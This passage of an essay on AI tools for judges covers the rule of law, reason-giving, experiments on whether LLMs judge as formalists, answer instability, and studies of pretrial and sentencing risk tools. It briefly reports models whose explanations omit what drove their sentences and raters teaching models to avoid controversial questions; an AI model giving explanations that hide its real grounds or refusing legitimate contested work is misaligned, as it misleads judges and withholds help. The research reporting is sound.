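Waldron's *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002) applies the idea to the disputed American presidential election of 2000, in which nearly everyone involved invoked the rule of law. Some thought officials recounting the ballots needed exact rules, for example on whether to count a ballot with a paper tab hanging by one corner. Others thought the law could require officials to judge what the voter had intended. Some regarded repeated lawsuits as the rule of law at work, and others as its breakdown.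 The political theorist Judith Shklar had already suggested that overuse had made the phrase meaningless.

Waldron thinks the phrase is essentially contested instead. He follows Gallie's account of such concepts, except that he thinks the rule of law may have no admired original for people to imitate. The people who disagree about it share a problem about 2,500 years old, which is how to make laws rule instead of men. The separation of powers, exact rules and a culture of legal argument are rival solutions. In his view, each side learns something from the rivalry about what is at stake. In *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, Waldron (2021) again denies that endless dispute is a reason to condemn the concept.

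He also warns against using the label to excuse lazy relativism. People can still be wrong about the rule of law. A tool that gave shorter sentences to the clients of one favoured law firm would violate the rule of law on all three accounts, so a builder can start by excluding designs like that.

Beyond such cases, a builder who chooses a definition takes a side. A vague definition doesn't avoid this. Suppose the builders of a drafting assistant tell it only to "uphold the rule of law". Whenever uniformity conflicts with a good argument for an exception, the model will still favour one or the other, depending on the texts it learned from and the people the company happened to hire to rate its drafts. Raters who manage courts might have preferred drafts that matched sentences in earlier cases, while raters who defend clients might have preferred drafts that answered the defence at length.

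The builders could instead tell the model to apply the guideline in force on the date of the offence, to answer each party's main argument, and to flag any argument that would require departing from the guideline. These instructions are not neutral either, but a judge or a legislator can read them and object.

### The case for consistent machines

Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace appeal judges, which is a more radical proposal than having it advise them. He uses a formal account of the rule of law because it is the one machines are most likely to satisfy, and he focuses on congruence.

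The case for machines begins with what Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments. A judge may be harsher after her football team loses, or consistently harsher than her colleagues. They cite American asylum cases in which applications were assigned to judges at random, yet one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Since their caseloads were comparable and the law was the same, the two judges can hardly both have been applying it correctly. For many applicants, the outcome must have depended on which judge decided the case, which the rule of law is supposed to prevent.

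Requiring judges to give reasons doesn't solve this problem. The strict judge can write a careful explanation for every refusal, but no one can give an applicant a good reason why her case went to that judge and not the lenient one.

The law professor Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did. He cares about the result, not the process. Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of courts, likewise thinks it a fallacy that machines must copy the way people work. He has also pointed to backlogs of about 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, which leave people waiting for a hearing with neither a decision nor reasons.

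Defenders of machines could add that consistent mistakes are easier to correct. If an appeal court discovers the recommender's rule about Sundays, it can have the builders remove the rule for all future cases, while correcting inconsistent judges takes an appeal for each mistake. But until someone discovers the rule, it adds six months to the sentence for every Sunday burglary, and it is hard to discover if the recommender doesn't explain its recommendations.

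This is a strong argument against tolerating the asylum figures, but a weaker one for the language models that courts might use today. Sunstein says that an algorithm with identical code gives identical results in identical cases. But real defendants don't have identical files, so a tool also has to ignore differences that shouldn't matter. The models that Hu, Xue and colleagues tested on Chinese cases often failed to do this.

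Some variation between judges may also be justified. Tasioulas points out that a judge who departs from a rule to avoid an injustice may be responding to reasons that other good judges would recognise. And if the law allows two to three years for a burglary, two judges who choose different sentences within that range have both followed the law. Tasioulas is willing to count this inequality as a rule-of-law problem, but notes that intuitions differ.

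### The duty to give reasons

Tasioulas's main reply is that how a court reaches its decision matters, even if the result is correct. In his view, the rule of law mainly serves respect for rational autonomy, a person's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. People use this ability when they read the law and decide what to do. A judge respects it by giving reasons, because the losing side can then understand the decision, see that she considered their arguments, and challenge her if she got the law wrong. Reasons also show that it was no coincidence that the decision matched the law.

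He doubts that machine learning can provide such reasons. There may be no explanation that anyone understands, or only one that specialists can follow. An explanation may also be of the wrong kind. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Lex Machina predicts the outcomes of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Those facts may forecast who will win, but they can't justify the decision. Finally, a good legal argument doesn't explain a decision if another program wrote the argument after the decision was made.

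Tasioulas first gave this argument in a lecture in October 2021, and it applies less well to current language models. They can discuss statutes and precedents, so they can at least give the right kind of explanation. But their explanations may not describe what caused their recommendations. In the study of six LLMs mentioned earlier, sentences varied with the defendant's sexual orientation, and no explanation mentioned it. Builders can partly test for this by removing the fact or precedent that a model gives as its main reason. If the recommended sentence stays the same, that reason probably didn't matter much.

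Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) would hold however accurate the machine became. He imagines a monster that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. It decides that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can only say that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. That answer explains how the monster produced the text but gives Tom no reason to pay.

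The monster's text would still contain the judge's reasons, since it matches her opinion word for word. Tom could read them and appeal against them, but he would lack a decision-maker who decided because of them. In a real system, that would be a practical danger, because a program that relies on snow to identify wolves will misclassify a husky on a snowy street. The monster never fails, so Tom's remaining complaint is that nobody weighed his case. People will differ over how serious that complaint is, but it seems to have some merit, and someone who loses in court may feel it strongly.

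Tasioulas identifies two further values that a machine can't provide. One is answerability. A judge commits to following the law and can stand behind a particular decision. The builders of a tool are responsible for its design, but none of them decided the burglar's case. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami has found that offenders prefer a human judge even when they know she might make more errors. The other is reciprocity, which means that citizens guide their conduct by the same laws that judges commit to applying. At a trial, each side argues about those laws and the judge responds.

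He doesn't claim that these values outweigh every gain in consistency or speed. An asylum applicant might well prefer a machine that applies the law correctly to an answerable judge who admits 5% of applicants. Critics also object that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges may invent their reasons after deciding. He replies that a human judge could at least live up to the ideal. That may be a good reason to keep human judges, but it doesn't help an applicant whose judge falls short of the ideal.

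When a tool only advises, much depends on how the judge uses the advice. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents an article by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, who argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision judicial. He thinks a court's authority to bind the parties depends on a human judge having written a justification specific to the case, and being able to defend it. In Abu Dhabi, a judge who adopts a machine's draft might be able to defend every line without having written any, which would meet half of De Oliveira's condition. She might satisfy Tasioulas's concern about answerability if she had worked through the case herself, but not if she had skimmed the draft and signed it.

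### Juries and support tools

The New South Wales appeal judge Kristina Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, raises a difficulty for this emphasis on reasons. The public accepts jury verdicts even though juries don't explain them and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. Stern suggests that the problem with machines may be the absence of a human and moral framework rather than of explanations.

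Her example shows that a legal system can accept some important decisions without reasons. But a defendant tried by a jury still gets most of what is on Waldron's list, including a lawyer, a chance to confront witnesses and a judge who explains the law. Tasioulas also sees the jury as a form of reciprocity, because ordinary citizens help to apply their own law. The unexplained recommender provides none of this, so it isn't legitimate merely because juries don't give reasons either.

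Stern also warns of what she calls technology creep. Courts accept a tool more readily if they regard it as support, although support can affect the outcome. Brazil's VICTOR system helps filter appeals to the Supreme Federal Court. A Chinese platform called Phoenix prepares draft judgments that judges review and sign, and it had been used in more than 15,000 cases, according to a report from April 2025. Stern doubts that anyone can be confident a court decided by the published standards if nobody knows what standards such a tool applied. The rule of law therefore matters even when a tool only assists a judge, whatever transparency duties a statute may impose.

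She adds that machines may compare better with judges where politics has compromised the courts. But governments and companies can also influence a tool. A government has to win over many judges to control a court, whereas a single instruction to a software supplier might change every recommendation.

### Codified and equitable justice

A widely used tool might also change what lawyers and the public want from courts. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which puts standardisation first. They predict that AI will move legal culture towards codified justice. They reason that because AI offers efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality, people will come to expect these qualities from courts, which will make AI more attractive. They expect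 the greatest effect where people now value discretion most, including in criminal justice and appeals. They also fear that AI will make the legal system harder to understand and more dependent on data, and leave people more alienated and disillusioned.

The prediction is plausible but hard to test, because courts were already moving in this direction. Virginia and England adopted sentencing guidelines without language models. Abu Dhabi's aims of speed and consistency fit the prediction, but the English rule that AI may not displace judicial discretion goes against it. Language models might also make equitable justice easier to provide, since they can read a long letter about a defendant's childhood that wouldn't fit on a worksheet. Whether they would give the letter due weight depends partly on how strictly they follow the written law, which researchers have begun to test.

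One response is to divide the work, giving routine cases to machines and difficult ones to judges. Re and Solow-Niederman think this creates new problems. One may be that judges lose the practice they need, a danger Tasioulas also sees. For example, a judge who has never sentenced an ordinary burglar may find it hard to recognise an unusual case.

The shift could also happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose a court publishes how often each judge departs from the recommended sentence. One judge gives a burglar a shorter sentence because he is nursing his dying mother, and the judge's departure rate rises. A colleague who ignores such circumstances has a lower rate and looks like the better judge. The court could also publish the reasons for departures, so that other judges could cite them in later cases. Leniency towards carers might then become consistent too, but it would also start to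 become a rule.

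## Should a model follow the written law or decide as judges do?

Suppose a statute limits an injured woman to a third of her losses. A formalist judge applies the limit because it is the law. Another judge thinks the limit is unjust and looks for a respectable way around it. Legal realists believe judges often do this, weighing consequences, policy and morality along with the law, and many think judges should. The builder of a tool that recommends decisions has to choose which judge it should resemble. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have run two experiments to test which kind of judge language models already resemble.

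### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. Each person acted as an appeal judge in a case based on a real prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

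Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants read an earlier ruling that required no such proof, which supported the conviction, and the others read one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters treated this difference as legally irrelevant, although a judge could perhaps see remorse as evidence about what the defendant had intended.

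Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The percentages below are calculated from the differences and regression estimates in the study.

| Share upholding the conviction | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
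| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Precedent supports reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character. The judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran conclude that the model is a competent formalist, like the students, while the judges are realists.

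The figures only partly support calling GPT-4o a formalist and the judges realists. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld 38 of 50 convictions. The precedent was only persuasive, so the model was free to depart from it, but a strict formalist would have done so less often. Posner and Saran suspect that the model had learned from its training data that most appeals fail. Sympathy could explain why only 40% of the judges upheld Horvat's conviction when the precedent was against him, but not why twice that share upheld it when the precedent was on his side. Each percentage comes from about eight judges, so some of this difference may be chance.

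### Telling the model to act like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried six ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one, they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every version of the case. In another, they told it that real judges consider sympathy. Its answers then mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant, and its decisions no longer changed with the precedent.

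Posner and Saran next had GPT-4o read *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's story about trapped cavers who kill and eat a companion. Fuller wrote opinions for five fictional judges with different philosophies. GPT-4o predicted that two of them would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. In the role of a legal realist, it argued that requiring proof of specific direction would make it harder to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. Posner and Saran think it mistook a realist for someone who explains why the law is good. They may be right, but a legal realist could also hold that view about war crimes and reach the same result.

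Asking the model to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing. The defendant's character affected its decisions under only one prompt, which told it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran remark that GPT-4o acted more like a judge when it was not asked to be one. But as they describe the result, the model in the scholar's role was more likely to approve the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did.

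They suggest that the model had absorbed what they call the official story, in which judges follow the law and never make it. This story appears in judges' opinions and in textbooks. Developers may also have trained the model to respect the law. Either explanation would make the habit hard to remove with a prompt, but they tried these prompts only on GPT-4o.

In 12 of 14 replications of the basic experiment, on later models and at other settings, the model was closer to the students than to the judges. GPT-4.1 was the exception at both settings. Gemini 3 Pro counts as closer to the students, but it differed from them by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. A model that followed the precedent nearly every time would show roughly that gap, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been much more formalist than the students. Llama 4 Scout and one run of GPT-4.1 responded to sympathy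 as the judges had.

### A car accident and two states

An appeal about war crimes is unusual work for an American judge, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

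The experiment varied three things, each in two ways, which makes 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, versions:

- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
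- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either Parker or the driver was the more sympathetic person. One version might have a paramedic where another had a drug dealer.

If the accident happened in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and the cap, while a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. Swapping Kansas and Nebraska reverses both answers. Sympathy for a party never changes the correct answer, so the design can distinguish a judge who follows the law from one who favours the more sympathetic party.

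GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the designated result in all 200 runs. The judges reached it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. The judges' results look less random when the cases are separated by the kind of law and by whether it led to the cap.

| Judges who reached the designated result | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 7 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
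| South Dakota's standard | 16 of 25 | 6 of 23 |

Judges followed the rule in 77% of cases and the standard in 46%. Since 48 of the 61 judges happened to get the standard, the overall rate of 52% mostly reflects how judges applied South Dakota's standard. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. The designated law required it in 28 cases, and they applied it in 19. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted an injured woman to receive full compensation, whether or not they liked her. With so few judges, either pattern could be due to chance.

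The design also has a confound, which Klerman and Spamann had recognised and Posner and Saran repeat. Wyoming has a rule that points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that points to the shared home, so the two states' laws differ in both form and content. If judges find it natural to apply the law of the place where a crash happened, they will appear to obey Wyoming's rule and defy South Dakota's standard. To separate the effect of form from that of content, the experiment would need a state whose rule pointed to the shared home, or one whose standard pointed to the place of the accident.

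### Is a departure from a standard an error?

The judges' other 29 decisions are errors only if South Dakota's standard has one right answer here, which Posner and Saran doubt. The standard requires a court to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. An official comment adds that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship on damages. South Dakota's highest court had applied the law of the shared home in two earlier cases, but a lawyer could distinguish both from this one. One judge who chose Kansas law seems to have used ordinary discretion, pointing out that the car was rented there, the accident happened there and Parker spent a long time in hospital there.

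The judges' written reasons don't support treating every departure under the standard as legitimate either, which would leave only three errors, all in Wyoming. Of the 26 judges who departed from the designated result in South Dakota, 14 misread the test. They concluded that the two people had no shared home because the driver had since moved away, but the test depends on where they lived at the time of the accident. So perhaps half of the 26 made a mistake, and the rest may have exercised judgment. Both of the Wyoming judges who avoided the cap invoked a public policy exception, which is at least a legal argument.

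GPT-5's perfect score is also less clearly a good result if the standard leaves room for discretion. GPT-5 chose the law of the shared home in all 100 South Dakota runs, applying the standard as though it were a rule. That makes the law more predictable, but a state that adopts a standard has usually accepted less predictability so that judges can respond to unusual facts.

Other models varied widely. The percentages are the shares of decisions that reached the designated result.

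| Model | Designated result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The two Llama models and GPT-4o tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had. GPT-4o mentioned the cap in seven of the 21 opinions in which it wrongly chose Nebraska law, while none of the 17 judges who made the same choice did. GPT-4.1's 50% came from always choosing the law of the shared home, even in Wyoming, where the rule forbids it.

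The models with perfect scores are among the newest in the table, and Posner and Saran see a clear trend towards "error-free allegiance to formalism". Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and both came with well-organised arguments from each side. But a builder who uses a recent model without adding instructions should probably expect formalist decisions.

### Formal law or law in action

Posner and Saran ask whether developers should train AI on formal law or on "law in action", the legal realists' term for what courts actually do. According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result of their first experiment could show either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom.

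The case for formal law begins with the legislature's right to decide. The Kansas legislature chose to cap damages, and a judge who uses a vague standard to avoid the cap overrides that choice. In this case, avoiding the cap would also make the driver pay about half of the full award himself. The legal system can also remove a bad law openly. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial, and the highest courts of 14 states have struck down caps of this kind. Such a ruling applies to everyone, and people can read and criticise it, whereas quietly avoiding the cap helps only the plaintiffs who happen to get a willing judge.

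Realists reply that legislators can't foresee every case, so somebody has to adjust the law to the person in court. Posner and Saran argue that judges who do this avoid absurd or unpopular results and help maintain public confidence. They also value variety among judges, whose different philosophies may together produce something that one model can't. A defender of judicial practice could add that courts rarely strike down a law unless some judges have first become uncomfortable applying it. If every court relied on the same formalist model, fewer judges might feel that discomfort.

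They doubt the model mainly because it resembles law students. If GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, they reason, law students would be too, and hardly anyone believes that. But students could be worse judges overall and still be right about this appeal, just as a first-year medical student who follows the dosage chart may do better on one prescription than an experienced doctor who ignores it. The comparison with students would show that formalism is a fault only if the judges departed from precedent because of something they had learned on the bench, which is hard to believe given their erratic results in the war crimes case.

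A stronger objection to training a model on judges' actual practice is that it could make the model's opinions dishonest. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy seems to have affected the judges' decisions, but none of them gave it as a reason. A model that fully imitated them would decide on one ground and write an opinion on another. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

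A tool that only advises should probably report the result under the written law and leave any departure to the judge. Suppose the tool reports that Kansas law applies, that it caps Parker's award at a third of her losses, and that some judges have used a public policy exception in such cases. The judge can then depart from the formal result and explain why. If the tool has already departed from that result and presented its answer as a neutral reading of the standard, the judge may never learn that she had a choice. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, likewise conclude that AI should support human judgment instead of trying to replicate all of it.

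### When the law gives no clear answer

A model can follow the written law only where the law settles the question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested three leading models of 2024 on cases where it may not. They took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had a language model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then put each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with randomness set as low as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

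| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Agreement with the courts was close to chance, but the summaries were meant to make both sides equally strong, and the judges themselves had disagreed. The instability is more troubling. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. A judge who asked once would get a well-reasoned opinion for one side and wouldn't know that the next attempt might favour the other.

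These models are old, and OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions the researchers tried. In the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran later reran GPT-4o with the same settings and got a different outcome in 24 of 100 runs. GPT-5's 200 identical successes show that a model can be stable on a question with a fairly clear answer, but they are little evidence of how stable it would be on appeals that divide judges.

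A model's answer to a legal question can change when the question is reworded, as well as when it is repeated. Purushothama, Min and colleagues, in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' judgments about what legal texts mean shift with subtle changes in the prompt, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) urges similar caution. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises giving such questions to language models at all. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that answers about the constitution depend heavily on how the user frames the question and what counterarguments she offers. They infer that a judge can't avoid choosing between theories of interpretation by asking a model, because her framing will already favour one of them. GPT-5's results did hold up under one change of instructions, when Posner and Saran told it that it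 was taking part in an experiment.

A builder could make a tool stable by fixing its output, but this would only hide the problem. GPT-4.1 was perfectly stable about Parker's accident but wrong in every Wyoming case. A more useful tool would run a hard question 20 times, with the arguments reordered and reworded, and show the judge how the answers divided. If they split 12 to 8, she would at least know that she had to decide the question herself.

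Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed the judge from the bench. Posner, however, said in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that in a very close case he would want a person, not a language model, to toss the coin, "so we can argue about it".

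### Learning from past judgments

A builder who prefers law in action might train a model on judges' past decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* shows what the model would learn from 22,361 bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates either released the defendant on a personal bond, which is a promise to return with no upfront payment, or required a secured bond, which usually means paying money. They granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the cases.

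The researchers fitted a decision tree to the decisions of each of 21 magistrates. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant. The best tree for each magistrate matched between about 60% and 99% of decisions. The researchers then removed the cases that none of the good trees could predict, about 18% of the total. On the remaining cases, trees with no more than five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. This second result overstates the trees' accuracy because it leaves out cases they got wrong.

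They defend the removal by saying that the data were missing or faulty. They read the files of 100 removed cases and traced every one to a form error, a record from another county or a detail missing from the database. The missing details matter most here. In two family assault cases with the same legal classification, the magistrate released only one man on a personal bond because the other man's assault was more violent. Someone studying the database can treat that difference as noise, but a tool meant to treat people as individuals should take it into account, as the magistrate did. A model trained on the cleaned data would learn to ignore it.

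The magistrates also followed different decision trees. Similar cases got the same result 76% of the time before the same magistrate, but only about 55% of the time before different ones. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. A model trained on all 21 magistrates' decisions would learn a compromise that none of them had adopted, while a model trained on one magistrate's decisions would apply that magistrate's view of young defendants across the county. For 12 of the magistrates, whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 facts that best predicted their decisions. This doesn't prove that they considered race, since race may be correlated with something else they considered, but a model could learn the pattern either way.

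Training a model on outcomes without reasons teaches it judges' habits, including bad ones. Training on written opinions has a different fault. Opinions contain the reasons judges are willing to give, so a model trained on them can miss the judges' real motives. Posner and Saran give this as one reason for not training GPT-4o further on published opinions, which would never have mentioned sympathy.

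### Statutes, principles and ratings

A model that follows statutes and precedents takes its values from legislatures and earlier courts, which have some claim to authority that the model's builder lacks. But following them doesn't settle a case when they conflict. The two conflicting precedents in the war crimes experiment were real rulings by the same appeals chamber, ten years apart, and each participant saw only one. A model given both and told to follow precedent would have needed some further reason to prefer one.

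Caputo explains why more drafting can't remove this difficulty. He uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" gets much of its meaning from cases about particular things, and nobody can list every case in advance. Judges also need principles to apply past cases to new ones. If a court has ruled that the ban covers a motorcycle, it takes a principle to decide whether an electric scooter is similar in the way that matters, which might be its noise, its speed or its motor.

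Written principles are meant to supply that guidance. In Constitutional AI, one model compares pairs of answers using a list of principles, and developers use its preferences to train another model. Anyone can read the list and object to it, and it is easy to change. The values come from whoever writes it. The company Anthropic's first list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Caputo worries mainly that a model interprets words such as "fair" by their most common use in its training data, so minority views can disappear even when nothing in the list opposes them. The principles in Anthropic's list also all had equal rank, so a model told both to respect legislation and to compensate victims fully would have no guidance on which to follow in Parker's claim.

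Reasoning from very broad principles is also risky. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Sunstein thinks Justice Holmes went wrong by relying on a principle as general as the public welfare without testing it against narrower principles that could also explain the earlier cases.

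Training a model on ratings avoids having to define a good answer. People compare two answers, and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. This suits qualities that experts recognise but can't easily define, such as good reasoning in a judgment. But, as with the drafting assistant told to uphold the rule of law, the model learns the raters' values, and no one can tell from the finished model whose values those are. Ratings are also too expensive to collect for every new situation, and they can reward the wrong thing. Caputo reports that raters who were trying to make models harmless taught them to avoid any controversial question. A legal tool with that habit would be less useful in controversial cases, where judges most want help.

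Caputo proposes combining principles with cases. He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a judge should first discard interpretations that don't fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. He also draws on Sunstein's observation that people often agree about a case without agreeing on why. In Caputo's scheme, people would choose principles, a model would generate cases to test them, and people would decide those cases. Their decisions would then guide the model as precedents guide a judge.

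Under Caputo's scheme, the builders of a damages tool might ask a panel to rank respect for legislation against full compensation, then show them Parker's case under Wyoming's rule and under South Dakota's standard. The panel might apply the cap in Wyoming and refuse it in South Dakota, some members because they trust judges with discretion and others because they dislike caps. The tool would then have a usable answer under each rule. But if the next plaintiff had lost an arm in a Kansas factory, the two groups would have different reasons for thinking her case was like Parker's or unlike it. Caputo hasn't tested the scheme and says only experiments can show whether it would work.

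## Do the chosen values survive use by judges?

A specification controls what a tool recommends, but the judge decides what happens to the defendant. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow all of its recommendations to detain, but they override 10% of its recommendations to release for group A and 25% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
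|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 80 | 80 |
| Judge detains anyway | 8 | 20 |
| Released | 72 | 60 |
| Detained | 28 | 40 |

The tool satisfies demographic parity, but the court jails 12 more people from group B than from group A. Suppose also that 10% of the people the tool would release in each group would be rearrested, and that judges choose whom to override no better than chance. Then about 7 of the 8 people jailed by overrides in group A, and 18 of the 20 in group B, would not have been rearrested if released. An audit of the recommendations alone would miss this. But the judges may instead have had information about those 20 people that the tool lacked, in which case their decisions could be better than its recommendations.

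### Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, as part of reforms meant to reduce incarceration. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by 2016. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%, about a ninth as much. The 4-point rise probably also counts people who paid bail, so it isn't directly comparable with the 13-point rise.

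The recommendations still had some influence of their own. From June 2011, lower-risk cases came with a recommendation not to set money bail, while cases above a cut-off did not. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses this difference to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In marginal cases, recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. If judges would otherwise have let 30 of 100 such defendants go without money bail, they would let about 40 go with the recommendation.

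In earlier slides, Albright put the increase at 50% and reported that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, as in the invented example. The abstract of the current version doesn't repeat the racial finding, so that finding is less secure than the main result.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. From July 2002, the worksheets for many drug, larceny and fraud cases had a box that officials ticked to recommend an alternative punishment if the defendant's risk score was low enough. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but that it produced no detectable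 gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

The box did affect individual sentences. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper compares people just below the cut-off with people just above it, whose risk scores were almost the same. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it, and harsher sentences for people with higher scores offset the leniency. Judges who ignored the box also didn't have to explain choosing prison, because the guidelines counted both the ordinary sentence and the alternative as compliant.

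To find the tool's net effect, the researchers compared the change in eligible cases with the change over the same years in cases the tool didn't cover. In the 2023 appendix to their study, they estimate that the tool increased incarceration by 1 percentage point, sentence length by 4% and reconviction within three years by 0.8 percentage points. All three estimates are small enough that chance could explain them.

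Much of the difference between the tool's advice and the judges' sentences concerned age. Adopting the tool made young defendants 4 points more likely to be locked up relative to older ones. The 2019 paper estimates that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The 2024 version finds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Judges therefore prevented most of the harm to young people but gave up some of the reduction in imprisonment that the legislature wanted.

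The researchers found no statewide change in racial gaps, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap widened in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The appendix also compares defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer than other defendants', and young defendants' sentences were almost a quarter shorter than older defendants'. Both differences remained when the researchers controlled for a second risk score that included race, so the judges don't seem to have been correcting for a racial difference in risk that Virginia's tool missed.

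### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

Studies of a reform can mistake the effect of some other change for that of the tool. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its researchers believe was the first such trial to test how risk scores affect judges' decisions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) explains that it took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers gave judges the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases, and neither in the others. The county's own decision-making framework recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

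The trial covered 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending didn't change significantly. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

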